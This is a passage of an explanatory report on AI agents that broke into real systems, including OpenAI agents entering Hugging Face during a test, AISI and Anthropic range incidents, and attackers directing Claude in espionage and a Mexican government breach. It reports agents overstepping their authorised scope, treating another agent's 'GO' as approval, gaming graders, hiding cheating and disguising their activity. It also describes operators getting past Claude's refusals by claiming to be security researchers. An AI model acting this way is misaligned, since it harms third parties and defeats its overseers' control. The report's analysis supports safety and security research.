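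A second group of researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* on 25 September. They had reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data from public web links. Hugging Face told them that this material matched its own investigation's findings and that it had revoked the exposed access keys in July. The 80,000 pieces can't simply be added to the 17,600 actions, because the agents may have stored the same program many times or never run it.

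The links had stayed public for more than two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services, but not about this collection. Revoking the keys had made the credentials in it useless, but anyone could still read details of the company's internal systems. The researchers also found that agents had searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test. OpenAI had already said that the agents got into Hugging Face's messaging platform.

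The files in this outside evidence can prove that an agent read a secret, but no number of them can prove that it never touched a particular model. The claim that public models are intact therefore still depends on Hugging Face's own review.

### Where the accounts differ

On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that the malicious dataset had got in using two ways of running code on a worker. Its later timeline replaced the first of these with the file disclosure, which doesn't require running code, and OpenAI's report matches that timeline. The correction is important for other platforms because a platform that stopped datasets from running their own code would have closed the route first described, but could still have lost the worker's credentials through file disclosure.

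Some differences between the two companies remain.

| Point | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First commands as administrator in the Modal customer's application | 04:01 UTC on 9 July | 11:34 UTC on 9 July |
| Flaws used against the dataset workers | Two | Three |
| Nodes | Full control of one, then a presence on eleven | Full control of at least one |
| Administrator access through the shared secret | Two clusters | One cluster, plus a privileged pod in another |
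| Private customer data | Five datasets | Private rows and archives, with no total |
| Changes to source code | No unauthorised commits or branches found | A modified repository and a draft pull request |

Most of these differences can be reconciled. Hugging Face's earlier time is plausible because OpenAI gives the time of the first access it could confirm, and OpenAI's timeline shows that instructions for attacking the Modal customer's application were on the message board by 03:32. The third flaw in OpenAI's account let an agent read a small part of a worker's memory. Hugging Face may have left it out because its summary covers the two flaws that mattered most. The count of "at least one" node is also consistent with the count of eleven.

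The statements about source code are harder to reconcile. noze says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, but a pull request requires a branch, and OpenAI says there was one. Hugging Face may have meant that nothing unauthorised remained, since the branch had been deleted. OpenAI gives the more specific account of what happened during the attack.

The two companies also describe the intruder differently. The July timeline refers throughout to "the agent", whereas OpenAI and METR describe hundreds. Many agents worked through the same outside base and shared tools and credentials, so they could easily have looked like one persistent intruder in Hugging Face's logs. A defender who takes "the agent" literally might expect stopping one process to end the attack.

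Hugging Face's summary mentioned only a "third-party infrastructure provider". Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* says Reuters then reported that the agents had reached a Modal customer's environment. OpenAI's report describes the agents as confined to the customer's container, which fits Modal's account. The report also quotes Modal's assurance that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", but this is Modal's judgement of its own product. The assurance matters a good deal to Modal's other customers, but it made little difference to Hugging Face, because one badly protected application was enough to give the agents a base for the whole attack.

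## Why agents use access they were not given

OpenAI gave its agents security exercises but did not ask them to enter Hugging Face. Nobody asked for the break-ins by Claude and Gemini models either. Investigators have found evidence for several causes. An agent can mistake a real system for part of its exercise. It can also be unable to finish its task by permitted means, after training that rewarded it for finding some way to succeed. The people running it may also have left out instructions and safeguards that would normally restrain it.

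Much of the evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It can show whether an agent had noted, just before an attack, that the target was real. But the chain of thought may be incomplete, and OpenAI's safety overview for its GPT-6 Astra model stresses the need to audit models in ways that go beyond reading it.

### Taking a real system for part of the exercise

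Like a credential, an exercise has a scope, which covers the systems that contestants may attack and the methods they may use. Since Anthropic's prompts had ruled out internet access, its agents had some reason to treat everything they could reach as in scope. Anthropic points out that designers of such exercises often add realistic details. A convincing company website is therefore about as likely inside an exercise as outside one, so an agent that finds one learns little about whether it is still in the exercise. A machine in an unrelated cloud account is much harder to explain as part of the exercise.

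Anthropic's three models handled such signs differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually wrote in all four of its runs that the system it had entered was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real did not make it stop in any run.

Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then argued itself out of the concern. It did not recognise the certificate authorities for its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them. When automated scanners began to install the package, it assumed they were scripted characters.

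The internal research model, the newest of the three, also assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. It then noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic would have preferred it to stop sooner.

This is consistent with newer models behaving better, but it is weak evidence that they do. Each model had a different exercise and saw different signs, and Mythos 5 may never have seen one as clear as the unrelated cloud account. The two newer models also had only one run each. A fair comparison would put all three models in the same exercise and show them the same sign at the same point.

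OpenAI's models made the same mistake in an exercise run by Irregular, which also built Anthropic's exercise. OpenAI (2026) describes the same coincidence of names and the same false statement about internet access. A model broke into the real site, then found and used credentials to operate it. Since models from different developers made the same mistake after being given the same false description, the description probably contributed a good deal to it.

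Agents in the Hugging Face intrusion continued after questioning their own actions, so a mistaken view of scope does not explain it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described its use of a leaked token as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. A second agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent resumed as if somebody with authority had approved. Some agents read the same board and declined to take part.

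### Tasks without a permitted solution

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks. Before the incident, 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

That association is strong, but it does not prove that the 198 tasks are impossible. ExploitGym had warned that some might be. An agent can hardly tell a very hard task from an impossible one, because every permitted attempt fails.

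OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents may become more willing to break rules as they run out of permitted ideas. OpenAI's report that agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on supports this explanation. But longer runs would raise participation even if agents' willingness never changed, because they give agents more opportunities to find the board. If an agent had a 1% chance of finding it in each hour of work, it would have about a 10% chance over ten hours and 39% over fifty.

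Blocked tasks also preceded the earlier trouble at OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the internal package service fetch the files, but failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left the first message on what became the agents' board.

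In July, most of the agents worked out the correct answers to their tasks from ExploitGym's public code, which is cheating but harms nobody else. Some also read that the grader checked whether a contestant had exploited the intended flaw, and they posted this on the board. Many then kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answers, to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

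An agent also needs a way to give up. The Claude model in Anthropic's January case had no way to do so because of the fault in its harness, whereas OpenAI found that its own models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks.

### How training can reward shortcuts

Laboratories train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, it rewards a model that found the answer online as much as one that worked it out. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

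A small calculation shows why broken tasks are especially harmful in training. Suppose that the intended method succeeds with probability p, a shortcut succeeds with probability q, and every success earns a reward of 1. If the model takes the shortcut in a share s of its attempts, its average reward is

(1 − s)p + sq = p + s(q − p)

Training that increases a model's average reward will make it take a shortcut more often whenever the shortcut works more often than the intended method. On a broken task, the intended method never works, so the model gains from any shortcut that sometimes does, provided it tries the shortcut at least once.

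The designers can add a penalty c for shortcuts, which the grader catches with probability d. A shortcut that works with probability q then earns q − dc on average. If it works half the time and the grader catches a fifth of the attempts, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 before the shortcut earns less than failing. A smaller penalty is enough if the designers also reward the model for reporting that the task is broken. With a penalty of 1, the shortcut earns 0.3 on average, so a reward of 0.4 for reporting would exceed it. But that reward would also encourage the model to give up on solvable tasks where its chance of success is below 40%.

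OpenAI's records contain clear examples of such rewards. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its answer and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that had no function for setting it. The agent found that its browser had unrestricted rights on the machine, used them to change the time and was also rewarded.

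Probing of this kind and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July intrusion. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a side effect of training models to work together through an approved tool. The research model also had access to the message board and a route to the internet while it trained, so it could practise using both.

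OpenAI claims only that this reinforcement may have contributed to what the agents did in July. That caution is justified because the model was also becoming more capable during training, which by itself would help it find more shortcuts. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to retrain a model without the suspect tasks and compare the results. METR recommends such experiments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but they require access to a laboratory's training data and a lot of computing power.

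A laboratory cannot simply forbid shortcuts, because an agent that finds a faster method than its instructions suggest is often doing what its user wants. OpenAI says this makes it hard to draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts in training. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent finished a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

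### What a production harness changes

OpenAI tested the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with short, generic prompts and without most of its products' safeguards. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate of compromise can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in ChatGPT's harness with ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. It reports a similar result for its coding agent, Codex, whose system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

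If this result holds, ordinary instructions have a very large effect on a model whose training has not changed. But OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary, and it is reporting on its own product. "Can fall" describes a possible result, which may not be the typical one. The comparison also changes the harness and the prompt together, so their separate effects are unknown. A production harness might reduce intrusions by giving the model rules that it follows, or by making long unattended attacks harder.

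Even a real hundredfold reduction may be too small when many agents run at once. It would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a single agent found the 14 leaked tokens and shared them with the rest.

### AISI's runs on the open internet

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people, organisations or services in ten of the 122 runs.

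| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of the runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, the one that tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project. It left accounts and instructions in public for other agents, and later agents found and used them. The clean record of the other five models is also limited evidence, because they had only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without incident about 12% of the time.

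The GPT-5.6 Sol agent used access that nobody had given it. According to OpenAI, it found a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public and used it to look for a way into the simulated network. It also registered accounts with outside companies.

All the causes discussed so far were present to some degree. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe no solution existed within the permitted scope. But a blocked task can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task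 as intended.

AISI is unsure whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That shows it was responding to the risk of being caught, but an agent that believed it was playing an attacker in a simulation could have done the same.

Earlier in July, AISI reported that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, by which it meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives cheating rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, a relative of Mythos 5. The OpenAI model did worse in these evaluations, whereas the Anthropic model did worse in the 122 runs. Because the models and tests differ, neither result supports ranking the two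 companies.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then based an entirely simulated test on what it had learned from earlier incidents, again with the cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model started with no permitted methods left to try. AISI then watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses.

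In results published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The first two percentages would be consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If each model had 48 runs, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 would be much less certain, because a model with a true rate of 6% would still complete no attacks in 48 runs about one time in twenty.

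Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill. AISI counted completed attacks, so it would not have counted a weaker model's failed attempts. The higher rate therefore doesn't establish that Astra is proportionally more willing to attack.

AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks, so clearer instructions alone were not a full remedy. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Like the agent at Hugging Face that accepted "GO" from another agent, Astra looked for permission and then accepted it from a source that had no authority to give it.

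OpenAI's own test results are more favourable. According to Astra's system card, which describes the model's testing, it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card also includes independent findings of simulated attacks, which OpenAI left out of its launch announcement. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model may stay within bounds more often in ordinary work and still go further than its predecessor once every permitted route has failed.

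AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its test. A model that detects it is in a simulation may attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or less freely because it is being watched. The 29.2% figure could therefore overstate or understate the rate in the same situation outside a simulation. It also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, since most users don't switch off the classifiers or start the model from a list of failures.

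### METR's 44 incidents

In all the tests described so far, models were instructed to hack something. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, looked at agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of sandboxes or gave themselves extra privileges, while others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

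The list shows that this behaviour was not confined to one company or one badly configured exercise, and that it had been recorded two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It can't show how often agents behave this way, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. A company that searches its records carefully will also contribute more incidents than one that hardly looks. Some of the 44 cases don't involve gaining access at all, such as those in which an agent invented a result.

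METR wants outside researchers to investigate the worst incidents. They would establish how the agent reasoned at each stage, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Without such access, outsiders can describe what an agent did but have to rely on the developer's explanation of why it did it.

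### A failure of alignment or of security?

In this debate, alignment means that a model does what its developers and users intend, even when they have not spelled it out. Anthropic considers the three incidents it disclosed in July "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told its models to attack, misinformed them about the network and left the connection open. It found no sign that a model in those runs was pursuing a goal of its own.

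One view, which goes further than Anthropic's, is that these incidents were ordinary security failures. It holds that laboratories ran programs designed to break into computers, removed the filters and left a network connection open, so it is unsurprising that some programs did break in. Simon Willison describes AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies", which attributes the attacks to the people who ran the test. This view also points to fixes that engineers know how to make. They can close a network connection and check that it is closed, but nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it will always respect other people's property.

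Those who see a failure of alignment can answer that several of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, and did it anyway. Others with the same access declined, so access alone did not determine how an agent behaved. Containment also depends on people setting up every test correctly, and they keep making mistakes. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a later test with the internet off, but a configuration error still gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. And agents are useful largely because people connect them to real systems, where no sandbox can keep them away from everything valuable.

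In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger thezvi concludes that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough as models improve. Thezvi argues that developers must fix the training itself, which they do not yet know how to do. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi also blames OpenAI for letting the agents run for days without a person watching them.

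OpenAI says both the agents' behaviour and the test setup were at fault. It lists four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also accepts that it had not extended its product safeguards to these tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns in a commentary that OpenAI and Hugging Face each told the story in a way that suited them. Spreading the blame could suit OpenAI too, but the evidence supports its explanation. The production harness greatly reduced intrusions by the same models, if OpenAI's figures are correct, and different agents in the same environment made different choices. Changing either the setup or the agents' behaviour could have prevented much of the harm.

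Anthropic's incidents owe more to the setup than to training, because an accurate description of the network might have prevented them, although Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised a real company. Training played the larger part in the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had to defeat several controls to get there and some agents recorded their doubts as they did so.

Neither case involved what the economist Samuel Hammond calls a true "rogue AI", one that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites his distinction and asks whether an agent like OpenAI's would resist if its developers tried to switch it off mid-task. The July transcripts offer only indirect evidence on this question. OpenAI found that some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but it found little sign that they tried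 to deceive human reviewers.

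## Attackers who direct agents

Criminals and state-backed groups also use agents, deliberately directing them to break into systems. They give agents the slow work of mapping a network, searching files for passwords and keys, and testing which systems each credential opens. People mostly still choose the target and decide what to steal. Investigators rarely have both the attacker's instructions and a full record of the attack, so it is hard to establish how much an agent decides for itself.

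### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

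The attackers connected Claude to ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the attackers claimed to work for security firms and to be testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. An agent asked only to check whether a password works on a server can't tell who owns the server.

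| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets |
| Mapping the network | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Breaking in | 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a flaw | 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack |
| Using stolen credentials | Extracted them and tested what they opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
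| Copying a database | 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data | 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take |

Claude took credentials from internal services and configuration files, then tried them on databases, internal APIs and logging systems. In one operation, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the password hashes (scrambled forms of users' passwords) and created an account for later access. It also recorded what it had found so that another operator could take over.

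Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't say what it counted. If it counted requests, the figure is poor evidence of who made the decisions, because an agent that tries one password on 500 systems makes 500 requests after a single human decision.

Anthropic knew that a model was involved because it can monitor the systems Claude runs on. It inferred the model's autonomy from the pace, which reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed each request. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a person. But the attackers' own software tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next, so the pace doesn't show that Claude chose every step.

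Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Suppose an agent works for four hours on each operation and needs 12 minutes of a person's attention, which is within the table's range for copying a database. One person can then keep 20 operations going at once. If false claims double the time that person spends on each operation, the number falls to ten. Trying a false credential also produces a failed login, which the target may notice.

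Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. The report names no victims and gives no network addresses or file hashes that other companies could look for in their records. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. That may have helped those defenders, but everyone else has to trust Anthropic's account.

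The criticism is fair, because Anthropic could have published the attackers' addresses without identifying a victim. However, such details would mainly have helped to confirm the intrusions. Outsiders would need the conversations to check how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the report recommends AI for defence. Its admission about the false credentials is more credible because it goes against that interest by making Claude look less capable.

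### The breach of Mexican government bodies

On 25 February 2026, the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes Spanish-language prompts that told Claude to act as an elite hacker, find vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them. Gambit first said the campaign lasted about a month. In its full report in April, it dated the campaign from late December to mid-February and counted nine affected organisations, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

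Gambit attributes the campaign to one person. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands. The attacker passed stolen data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis.

That 75% is a share of commands, so like Anthropic's figure it doesn't measure who made the decisions. The number of prompts is more informative. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* reports more than 1,000, or roughly 20 to 35 a day, depending on how long the campaign is taken to have lasted. A person could easily write that many and read the answers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the attackers used the models to troubleshoot problems, which also suggests that a person was closely involved.

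Some evidence suggests that the attacker set a general aim and Claude picked out a valuable target within it. The targets included a water utility, where the attacker tried to get from the office network into the operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* quotes the industrial security company Dragos as finding that Claude "independently identified the OT environment's relevance to critical infrastructure".

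Gambit recovered forensic material showing how the attacker had used both models, so it didn't have to infer the use of AI from the attack's speed. This material is good evidence that the attacker used AI, but it doesn't establish how much data the attacker obtained. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

The stolen data reportedly include about 195 million taxpayer records, although Mexico has only about 130 million people. The count could still be right if the register includes companies, dead people or several entries per person. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) puts the total size of the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. That allows about 770 bytes for each taxpayer record, which is enough for a name, an address and some numbers.

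The attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws and stole data that included government employees' credentials, so the agencies would have to replace those credentials as well as fix the flaws. SC Media adds that Claude objected to requests to delete logs and command histories. The attacker overcame these objections by claiming to be an authorised security researcher, much as GTG-1002's operators had.

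### From a notebook server to a database

On 10 May 2026, Sysdig recorded an intrusion that started with the marimo flaw. Attackers had exploited the same flaw a month earlier to install malware from a Hugging Face Space. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) attributes the steps after the initial break-in to an agent.

The flaw gave the intruder control of a notebook server, and every later step used a valid credential. The server held two cloud credentials, which gave access to a store of secrets in Amazon's cloud. There the intruder found an SSH key, a private key for logging in to remote machines, and used it to log in to a bastion, a gateway to an internal network. A file on the bastion contained a database password, which the intruder used to copy the database.

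The intruder also sent the cloud requests through a relay service that kept changing the network address. Twelve requests for secrets came from 11 addresses within 22 seconds, so a defence that counts suspicious requests per address would have recorded only one or two from each.

Sysdig says the whole attack took less than an hour, but Clark's timeline runs for about 69 minutes, from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23 UTC. It includes a 48-minute pause between the end of the notebook session and the first use of a cloud credential. The intruder finished copying the database less than six minutes after that first use. In another post, Sysdig describes "no hesitation between steps", which fits those six minutes but not the pause. A person may have used the pause to review the credentials and start the agent.

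Sysdig didn't have the attacker's prompts and doesn't identify a model. Clark infers an agent from four features of the commands:

- The intruder copied tables with plausible names from a database that nothing on the bastion had identified.
- One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do".
- The commands marked where each result ended, kept the results short and hid error messages, which suits a model that has to read the output.
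- Passwords and names from one result appeared in the next command.

The first feature is weaker than it looks because the intruder had asked for a list of tables eight seconds before copying one, and may have taken the names from that list instead of guessing them. A person could also have left the comment. Clark objects that no person could work from six addresses at once, but the relay service changed the addresses automatically.

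The comment and the output format suggest that a model wrote the commands, though a person could have asked a chatbot for them and pasted them in. The fourth feature is better evidence that an agent chose its steps during the attack, because somebody or something had to read each result before writing the next command. All eight sessions on the bastion took place within 113 seconds. An agent is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is less direct than in the other two cases.

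Clark doesn't say who owned the systems. If researchers had set them up as a decoy, the case would still show how such an agent works, but not that it harmed a real organisation.

### AISI's simulated company network

Controlled tests avoid much of this guesswork, because the testers know which model is running and what it has been told. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing credentials, moving laterally between machines and tampering with the company's software build system. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

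Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed two attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and later raised the count to three. The last three rows come from a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, published in July and updated in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

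| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, summer 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

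Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model with a 45% chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer out of ten about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The rise from three to six could therefore be luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other range, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The improvement is therefore probably real.

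The average number of steps can also be misleading, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done less than half the work.

Results also depend on how long the agent is allowed to run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. A model that failed within the limit might therefore succeed with more tokens.

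### What a range without defenders leaves out

The simulated company has no security staff or defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alerts. The designers also made sure that a route to the database exists, whereas a real intruder may spend days on a network that has none. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network.

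Defenders would matter most when an agent starts trying stolen credentials. On the range, the agent can try a password on every machine and carry on after 19 failures, but on a monitored network those failures might lead somebody to disable the account before the agent reaches the machine that accepts the password. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on the range therefore can't be assumed to do as well against a defended company.

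In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes an exercise in which agents attacked a test copy of its research platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps, for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI doesn't say whether those alerts came early enough to stop the attack.

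Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests carried out with OpenAI, Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol more at attacking than at evading detection. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% in multi-stage attack scenarios, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion tasks. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. These results are modest evidence that monitoring will remain useful, because they cover two models from one company and the evasion tasks belong to a suite of only 22 challenges.

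### New methods, or speed and number

Clark calls the change agents bring "one of cost, not capability". Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as a "fundamental shift" and warns that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out large attacks. The two views are closer than they sound, because Anthropic also reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and focused its own development on connecting them.

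Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In Irregular's tests, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. It was a memory corruption flaw, which lets an attacker make a program overwrite its own working data, and attackers have exploited this type of flaw for decades. A method familiar to experts can also be new to the person using it, as when a model gives a beginner the ability to break into a network.

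The three cases mostly support Clark. The attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness and used stolen credentials to get further. The agents helped mainly by doing work that used to take up a skilled person's time, such as making sense of an unfamiliar database.

Agents make that work cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full attempt at the range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the range, so these are prices for attempts, not successful attacks. But an unreliable model can still be useful. One that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, like Kimi K3, has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts help an attacker who can choose among many poorly monitored networks much more than one who has to get into a particular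 well-defended company.

Experiments with people could show whether a model gives attackers new abilities or only makes them faster. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps its users. If beginners with a model complete attacks that beginners without one can't complete in any reasonable time, the model has given them a new ability. If experts succeed equally often with and without a model but finish sooner with one, it has only made them faster.

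Incident records could also help. If agents mainly add speed, investigators should find more victims per attacker and shorter gaps between the theft of a credential and its use, but the victims should still be organisations with weak defences. If agents add ability, investigators should start to find well-defended victims that used to keep such attackers out, and attackers with no earlier skill. The Mexican case comes closest to this second pattern, since one person reportedly got into nine organisations. However, ThreatCluster's summary cites outdated security practices as a significant factor, and nobody has established how skilled the attacker was.

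Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. That is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about quiet theft, which victims may not notice for months. Developers can also monitor and restrict models they run themselves. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group used Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no records with the developer, and AISI estimates that these models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Investigators of those attacks will have to rely on evidence like Sysdig's, so they may often be unable to tell whether an agent was involved.

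## Credentials issued to agents

Most agents are given credentials by the people who deploy them, so they don't have to steal any. A coding agent gets access to its company's repositories, and an assistant that books meetings gets access to a calendar and a mailbox. An outsider can still steal these credentials or trick the agent into misusing them. The harm then depends largely on how the owner set up the access.

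### Three ways to give an agent access

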